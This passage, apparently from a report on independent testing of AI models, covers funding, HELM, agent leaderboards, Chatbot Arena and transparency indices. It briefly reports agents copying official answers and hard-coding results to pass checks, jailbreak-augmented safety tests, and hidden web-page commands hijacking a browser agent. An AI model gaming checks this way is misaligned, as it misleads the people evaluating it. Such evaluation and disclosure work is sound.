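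One current example is a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science and mathematics, launched with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October 2026. It will support mathematicians who check, explain and build on AI-written mathematics. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts and withdrawn three of them a day later. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's $5 million pledge as a response to criticism from mathematicians.

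The foundation manages the grants, so a mathematician who finds a serious error doesn't have to ask OpenAI for the next grant. But the donors helped decide that the fund would be for mathematics, so a researcher who wants to know whether the same models help people build weapons can't use it. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and use of its model Claude, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026). The foundation can redistribute money among projects, but it can't replace access to Claude if Anthropic withdraws it.

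Abdalla and Abdalla describe a pooled fund that cigarette companies ran for decades. It became the Council for Tobacco Research and had distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 it had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The companies later showed jurors a list of the universities they had supported. Pooling the money did not make the research more independent, because the donors still controlled which projects were funded.

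A levy for independent testing would make payment compulsory. At 0.01% of revenue, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 million a year, enough for at least three of the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The company couldn't stop paying after a bad report, but it could lobby for a lower rate or for friendly people on the committee that awards the grants. A government short of money could also spend the proceeds on something else. And because the fund would grow with the industry's sales, assessors would have a mild interest in the industry's success.

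### Government grants and public computing

Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and non-profit bodies fund far more AI papers than companies do. But their budgets are small beside the industry's. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Much of the company money went into building products, so the comparison is better evidence of who can afford large models than of who can afford to test them.

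Public money can also come under industry influence. Abdalla and Abdalla recount how two tobacco companies worked with politicians to block federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. In AI, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness. Researchers funded by such a programme receive company money even if they applied to avoid it. Grants from government AI institutes raise separate questions, because those institutes themselves need developers' cooperation.

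Public computing gives researchers machine time instead of money. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre for NAIRR, the shared national AI research resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner. Allen and Taufer report that the centre is still defining how the permanent resource will work. NSF's current award for ACCESS, an existing computing programme, ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer ask whether the new system will reach researchers at poorer institutions and whether those researchers will know how to use it.

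States are also building computers. New York's Empire AI consortium supports AI research in the state, and the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) announced private funding for projects connected with the consortium.

Demand can easily exceed what these public computing schemes supply. Canada's national research platform met only about 20% of academics' demand for GPUs in the years before 2023. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a public machine big enough for today's largest run would have only a fifth of the capacity needed for the largest run a year from now. This matters less for assessors than for academics who want to build a frontier model, because assessors rarely need to train one. Their bigger difficulty is still getting access to closed models.

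### A budget that depends on credits

To test closed models, academics have to buy access or accept it as a gift. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programmes offering safety researchers about $1,000 in free credits.

The study of medical advice in English and Spanish includes 40,000 exchanges. If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge, and the price is $10 per million tokens, one full round uses 80 million tokens and costs $800. The developer updates its chatbot every few months, so the team wants to repeat the test each quarter. A public grant pays the student $75,000 a year, and the developer gives the team $1,000 in credits.

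| Round | Full cost | Credits available | Exchanges the team can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $800 | $1,000 | 40,000 |
| April | $800 | $200 | 10,000 |
| July | $800 | $0 | 0 |
| October | $800 | $0 | 0 |

In April the team could ask each question twice in each language instead of ten times, which would give less precise results. By July it could not test the new version at all, although the student's salary would continue. The credits make up just over 1% of the year's planned costs of $78,200, but the project could not continue without them. If the January results embarrassed the developer, the team would be asking it for more credits just as the paper came out.

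The solution is to budget $3,200 for all four rounds in the original grant application and treat any credits as a bonus. More demanding tests are harder to fund this way. Epoch allows a model up to a million tokens for each FrontierMath problem, so at the same price one run through all 338 problems could cost $3,380, and ten runs for each of ten models could cost $338,000. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing alone, while most academic AI researchers have no cloud budget.

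## Running a university benchmark on publicly available models

A university team with a budget and an ordinary paid account can test most commercial models, as far as the terms of service allow. It usually does this with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Teams often publish the results as a leaderboard, a table that ranks models by score. Much of this work follows the pattern of HELM, a Stanford benchmark that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

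### How HELM compared models

Before HELM, developers mostly picked their own tests. The Stanford team found that the average model had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common.

A scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. A metric is a quality that the team measures in the answers. HELM used seven: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Applying these to 16 scenarios gives 112 combinations, of which the team measured 98. The extra metrics revealed faults that accuracy alone would miss. For example, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the team altered the text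 with changes such as typing errors.

The team also gave every model the same prompts, each with five worked examples before the question. Earlier papers had used different prompts, and some had trained the model on the task first. Changes in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%, so two companies' published scores were hard to compare, even on the same test.

HELM tested 30 models and raised the average share of core scenarios on which each had been evaluated to 96.0%. The team spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. It published every prompt and answer so that anyone could check the scoring, and acknowledged that some models might do better with other prompts. Some of the 30 models, including Anthropic's, were closed to the public, so even this project needed some developers' cooperation.

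### Mean win rate

HELM ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average across all scenarios. If every model is tested on every scenario, this equals the share of all its head-to-head comparisons that the model wins.

Suppose three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, take five tests. Birch's developer then adds a cheaper version, Birch Mini, which scores one point below Birch on every test.

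| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Birch Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 84 | 76 | 55 | 75 |
| Law | 78 | 71 | 58 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 81 | 74 | 49 | 73 |
| Translation | 62 | 70 | 51 | 69 |
| Summaries | 65 | 69 | 57 | 68 |
| Average score | 74 | 72 | 54 | 71 |
| Mean win rate, three models | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | |
| Mean win rate, four models | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

With three models, each has ten contests. Alder beats Cedar five times and Birch three times, which gives 8/10. Birch beats Cedar five times and Alder twice, which gives 7/10. Adding Birch Mini gives each model five more contests. Birch wins all five of its new contests and rises to 12/15, while Alder wins three and falls to 11/15. Birch now leads, although neither its answers nor Alder's have changed.

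In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) of IBM Research found that the top two models in HELM, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the table included a weaker Cohere model. Developers often release several sizes of a model, so this can easily happen by accident. A developer could also cause it deliberately by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model.

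The IBM team also estimated that a different, equally reasonable choice of scenarios would have swapped the top two models about 22% of the time. The number of questions mattered much less, since a tenth of them produced nearly the same ranking. This is useful for a university team that pays by the question.

Another criticism, made in *InstructEval* (2023), is that win rates hide the size of the differences. Birch's one-point win over Birch Mini in mathematics counts as much as Alder's 32-point win over Cedar. However, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examined how many test sets a developer would have to train on to push a chosen model into first place. By its main measure, mean win rate was the hardest ranking method to manipulate this way on both test collections. A ranking that resists this kind of manipulation can still be vulnerable to adding weak models. HELM's later leaderboards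 for safety, long documents and Arabic use average scores instead of win rates.

### What became of HELM

Stanford's team kept adding to HELM for three years. In December 2023 it released a smaller general benchmark, described in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). It later released HELM Capabilities, which has five harder tests, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of helm*).

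*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) put 24 models through five tests of risks such as fraud, violence and discrimination. One test also penalises models for refusing harmless questions such as "How can I kill a docker process?", which is a programmer's question about stopping a piece of software. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. The team stressed that a good score did not make a model safe, because the tests left out many risks.

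Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, graded the answers on four of the five tests. Both companies also had models in the ranking. The team chose these graders because some other models refused to grade offensive material. On the hardest batch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the answers. If a team dropped the ungraded answers, a bad model could score too well, because its worst answers would be the most likely to be missing.

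Companies took part in some of the later work. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, produced a leaderboard for long documents with the luxury group LVMH, and paid for it through a programme for industry affiliates. The centre produced another leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, and *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) reports that the company's own model came first. The team switched off the optional "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and left out models that can't answer without it. These choices may have put some strong rivals at a disadvantage. They don't show favouritism, and the team published all the models' answers, but readers have reason to check such choices when a partner's model wins.

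HELM is no longer a guide to the newest models. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* put the project into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers still maintain the software, and the existing results tables remain online, but the team will not add new evaluations to them. Parts of the software may stop working as AI developers withdraw old models or change how other software connects to them.

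### Reading the logs of AI agents

HELM tested models that answer a prompt with text. Many newer products are agents, which finish a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Agents take longer to test and can fail in more ways.

A Princeton-led team built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to benchmark publicly available models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The tasks included fixing software, repeating scientific analyses and handling airline bookings. The team cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once.

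The team also saved a log of each agent's actions. It used an AI tool to search logs from four of the benchmarks for suspicious behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. The logs revealed faults that the scores had hidden:

- In eight cases, agents found the official answer to a question online instead of working it out.
- Some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the automatic checks.
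- Agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark may give that the same zero as an agent that safely gives up.
- One scaffold for the airline test contained real test questions among its worked examples. It came from the benchmark's own official files, and the team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs. It then threw those results out.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

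The first two faults make an agent look better than it is, and broken equipment makes it look worse. Only someone with the logs can tell how much these faults affect a score. The team released its logs, so other researchers can look for problems it missed.

### Can agents do research?

More recent academic work has moved to tasks that cannot be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

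Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, from repairing faulty GPU servers to running hundreds of experiments, but their scientific judgement was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

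The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Anonymous reviewers would have had no such stake, but they are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Anyone can also check whether a paper has excess pages, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders.

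The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the original scaffold had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared. The study covered only two research questions, too few for a reliable success rate, and stronger models have come out since. Its method can be reused more easily than its results, because every new unpublished paper can supply a fresh test.

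### How a benchmark goes wrong

Using unpublished papers protected Kirgis and colleagues from a long-standing problem in the field. Test questions get into a model's training data, and the model can then recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. The usual sign is a much higher score on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Liang and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how much this had affected HELM. To study the problem, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained "cheating" models on the test questions for all ten HELM Lite scenarios, which was possible because HELM is open. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath's problems secret to prevent models from training on them.

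The model can also change during a study. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. Resellers may also serve a compressed version that behaves differently. A team can detect such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. With 1,000 questions, a fall from 80% to 70% correct is far too large to be due to chance. Even an announced update can cause confusion. HELM Safety tested the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic released a newer version in October, before the results appeared.

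A test stops being useful when the best models all score near the top, because small differences may then reflect chance or errors in the questions. On HarmBench, the hardest of the HELM Safety tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 out of 1. Kaiyom and colleagues then gave nine models a version with automatically generated jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281. Claude's fell to 0.879, so its first score was near-perfect partly because the original prompts were less adversarial.

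That is also an example of weak elicitation, in which the tester fails to draw out what a model can do. If a better prompt, more thinking time or better tools raise the score sharply, the original elicitation was weak. In HAL, scaffolds built for a particular task usually beat a general one running the same models, but in 21 of 36 comparisons a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which can be falsely reassuring if the test is about building weapons.

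Rising costs leave gaps in the results table. HAL's runs cost less than $2 each on average, whereas Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in model fees for a single attempt at one paper. The HAL team left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000. OpenAI had given the team free credits to test OpenAI models. Such gifts can affect which companies' models a leaderboard covers, even if they don't affect the scores.

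### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and tried to avoid several of these problems by letting the public set the questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates how likely each AI model is to beat each of the others. The questions change daily, so the test is harder to memorise and has no obvious ceiling. Chatbot Arena became one of the industry's most closely watched rankings, and in April 2025 its organisers announced they were turning it into a company, LMArena.

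Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the Arena of favouring large developers. The researchers studied 243 models and about two million contests, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

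Picking the best of several scores raises a rating even when the models are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Real versions also differ (two versions of another model ended up 38 points apart), so a company can choose the one that voters like most.

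Private testing also gives companies more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks.

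The operators disputed the paper's figures and its simulations. They said they published a score only for the version a company actually released, so a company could not simply advertise its best test result. They also denied that it was unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. Their reply has some force, because a lucky early score should fade if a released model keeps collecting votes. But new votes do not remove the advantage of having tried 27 versions on the same kind of voters, and readers of the leaderboard never saw how the other versions did.

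Several of the critics also had an interest in the matter, because they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had submitted its own models to the Arena. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere's involvement also made the work possible, because the team used Cohere's models for the experiment and data that Cohere had received from the Arena.

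Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A university team that tests released models through its own account can publish every score without asking the developers, but it can't stop them from practising in private on questions it has already published.

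## Scoring companies on what they disclose

Benchmarks measure only how a model behaves, but academics can also check whether its developer has published what data it used and who tested the model before release. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Stanford centre behind HELM runs with researchers from Princeton, MIT and elsewhere. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many products, as GPT-4 did for ChatGPT.) The team needs no special access, so it can score companies that refuse to take part.

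The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In July 2026 the official results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 edition as current.

### How the team produces a score

The team starts by writing 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and tests, and 36 cover its release and use. Outside researchers and a five-member advisory board reviewed the list.

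Assessors then choose companies and gather information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 developers for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had four weeks to write it. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that its team was too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer.

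The team also picked six companies that had not sent reports, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and searched their public documents itself. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched the same material. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. Using one company's model to gather evidence about that company and its rivals could bias the results, but the agent found extra information on exactly the average number of indicators for Anthropic, and people made all the scoring decisions.

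Two team members then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them by correcting or adding to what it has disclosed. This stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The team then publishes the scores with a report on each company. The 2025 edition took a year to produce.

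To earn the point for the indicator "Licensed data sources", a developer must disclose the five largest sources of data it licensed to build its model. The scoring notes define a source as the entity that supplied the data, and mention that the Associated Press is reportedly one of OpenAI's. The entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reads "Not disclosed", so OpenAI scores 0. News coverage of the Associated Press deal doesn't count, because the team scores only what a company has itself made public. Of the 13 companies, only IBM earned this point.

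The 0 means that OpenAI did not name its suppliers. It is not evidence that the licences were unfair or the data was poor. Similarly, a company could earn a point for fully describing how it treats its data workers even if it treated them badly.

### How far the scores really fell

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

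| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The overall average fell by 17 points, but the average for these nine fell by only 6. Most of the difference comes from the change in which developers were scored. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Changes among the nine also varied widely, with large gains at IBM and Writer partly offsetting falls at the other seven.

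The team also changed the questions in 2025, keeping only nine indicators the same, reworking 36 and adding 55. In 2024 a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The average score on the capabilities questions fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. A company that published the same documents in both years could have lost points. Some questions became easier, though. For example, the team now asks for a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them.

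Wan and colleagues also found information that companies had given in 2024 and then withheld:

- AI21 Labs had reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and had given figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but named nobody in 2025. Its document on GPT-4 had explained how staff and automated systems caught people who misused the model. The equivalent document for its newer o3 model had far less on this.
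- Meta had said how many chips it used to train Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It also published no technical report on Llama 4.

These examples show that some companies withdrew information, but not how much of the fall this explains. Among the large developers, Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is probably the best evidence of a real decline in disclosure, because Meta wrote its own report and had an open-weight flagship model in both years. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. In 2024 Mistral wrote a report on a model that anyone could download, but in 2025 it sent no report, and the team assessed a closed model from public documents.

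### Does scoring change what companies publish?

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that scoring companies leads them to disclose more. The team relied on its own searches in 2023, but for the second edition it asked companies to write reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a document describing a model and its limits, for the model being assessed. The company Writer disclosed that training its model used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

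Some of the improvement was less substantial. Scores for the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies in the index used no outside data workers and disclosed this.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies rarely explain why they change their practices. For comparison, they cite a follow-up to the *Gender Shades* audit of face recognition. The three systems in the original audit had become much fairer a year later, while two systems the auditors had not tested before had gaps as wide as those in the original audit. The transparency index shows no such pattern. Companies scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point below those scored before. The newcomers may have prepared by reading the 2023 questions, or being asked for a report may matter more than having been graded before.

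In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that did not. One reason is that a company can reveal things outsiders would never find, such as how it organises the staff who build its models. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public information, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a low total may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to spend weeks on a report.

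A company can make this effort later in the process. Anthropic did not write a report, but it discussed its draft scores with the team at length and finished ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written one.

Information that a company publishes only to gain a point is still public, so the link between effort and score is not entirely a flaw. But it means the index can change behaviour only while companies care about their scores. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the table, with 31 to 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

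### The objection from open-model researchers

Within the month, researchers who build open models published a detailed rebuttal of the first edition on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They called it "mostly a pay-to-win game" in which companies could hire staff to write documents for every item on the list. GPT-4 had scored 48 out of 100, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it was made. By the critics' count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only three points.

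They also said the index treated open models unfairly. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, which an international research collaboration had released for anyone to download. It lost points on questions designed for paid online services, such as how many people the model affects. The developers of a downloadable model can't know that without spying on its users. The critics also found answers that the team had missed. For example, the project's research paper named the owner of the computers used for training. They rescored BLOOM-Z from 53 to 85. They disclosed that they had an interest in the result, because they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had.

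In replies quoted in the critics' post, the index authors said that releasing weights could earn points on six indicators, and that developers could also earn points by stating that they did not store or sell user data. The first reply is weak, because GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released its weights. The second is more reasonable. The critics thought researchers should not have to deny things they had obviously never done, but Bommasani and colleagues later explained that they require explicit statements so that anyone can repeat the scoring without guessing.

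The 2024 results partly supported both sides. StarCoder, an open model from a group that again included Hugging Face, came first with 85 points after its developers wrote their own report, so an open model could do very well on the original questions. StarCoder scored 32 points more than BLOOM-Z had in 2023. This fits the complaint that the 2023 search had missed a lot, although StarCoder was a different model and its developers had disclosed new information.

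Critics had also objected that a small developer renting computers might not know how much energy it had used. In the 2025 edition, the team awards the point if the developer says it doesn't know and names the company that has the figure.

But open weights count for only one of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek scored 32 for a model that anyone can download, while OpenAI scored 35 for o3, which is closed. A university team with enough computing power may gain far more from studying the internals of DeepSeek's model than from the extra documentation behind OpenAI's three-point lead.

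### An author's move to Google

Kevin Klyman of Stanford, the latest edition's second author, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the edition appeared. The paper states this on its first page. It adds that the team had settled all the scores before he started, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani, another of the project's leaders, independently reviewed his contributions.

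Those were sensible precautions, and nothing in the results suggests favouritism. Google's score fell from 47 to 41, and two people had scored every indicator. But the disclosure gives the date Klyman started work, and people usually discuss a job well before they start it. The team scored companies in July and August and heard their objections in August and September. A stricter rule would require researchers to stop taking part in decisions about a company as soon as they start discussing a job with it.

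The Stanford centre and its parent institute also have partnerships with several of the companies in the index, including Google and IBM, which has the record score. Wan and colleagues declare these partnerships and say they did not affect the results. Readers can check the basis for many of IBM's points, because its answers are public and often specific. For example, only IBM and Writer gave a cost for their models, and IBM broke its figure of $10 million down by stage.

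### The AI Agent Index

A second university-led project applies a similar method to AI agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers came from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and several other institutions.

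Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent but did not add them up into a score. This avoids some of the problems that the open-model researchers had complained about. The database distinguishes between "None found" (no public information), "None" (a confirmed absence) and "Not applicable", so a developer isn't faulted over a question that doesn't apply to its product. The drawback is that companies have no ranking to climb. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

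Safety was again the weakest area. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories. Two agents, from Manus and Moonshot AI, had information in only one.

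Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a safety test of that model doesn't cover the tools and permissions another company has added. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a web browser that carries out tasks with little chance for the user to step in. In 2025 security researchers found that attackers could give it commands by hiding text in a web page. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent.

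A company may have tested its agent even if its entry is empty. For instance, HubSpot names a firm that tried to break into its agent platform, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. The researchers did not test any of the agents, so they could not judge whether those with the most documentation were the safest.

### Information that only regulators see

New laws could make some disclosures compulsory. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, one of the subjects on which companies have always scored worst. Wan and colleagues matched their 2025 indicators to the EU's template for this summary and expect scores to rise in later editions. They also point out that the Act requires developers to publish little else.

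Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* compares what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. It warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure. A company could then tell a regulator more than before while its score on a public index stayed the same or fell. Academics outside government could not check what the regulator had received.

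## Testing without the developer's permission

Most benchmark questions are harmless, and anyone can read what a company publishes, but a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it for things the terms of service forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others ruled out much of this work. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Most of the 23 authors worked at universities, and many had run such tests themselves.

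### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company blocks the old credit card and email address. A university team may also lose an account it needs for unrelated studies.

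Breaking the usage rules is also a breach of contract, so the company can sue. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Two American laws add to the risk, and some violations of either are crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. A developer could argue that a jailbreak does this, although it is unsettled how well the law applies to someone who only types prompts. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets companies sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works.

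Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues describe come from computer security and social media. In their closest AI example, OpenAI tried to get a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times* dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations. She said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A study of whether a model gives racist answers, for example, may not involve a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers.

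### The NYU Ad Observatory

A company can obstruct outside research without going to court, as Facebook did in its dispute with New York University. The university's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, so that researchers could study how advertisers chose their audiences. Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. They also lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

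Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy under a Federal Trade Commission order. After the researchers had lost their access, an official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Fear of legal action can have a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X in case its owner, Elon Musk, sued them. (The European Commission has since fined X, partly over researchers' access to data.)

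AI developers have even more control over researchers' access than social media companies do. Many social media posts are public, but a chatbot's answers appear only to the person who asked, and the leading models require an account. A researcher whom the developer bans can't collect any new answers.

Longpre and his co-authors learned from conversations with colleagues that some researchers picked milder problems to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own machines, where nobody could close their account. Longpre's team accepts that this sample was skewed. It left out people who had avoided safety research altogether, so the real effect may be larger.

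### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two such promises, one not to sue these researchers and one not to suspend their accounts.

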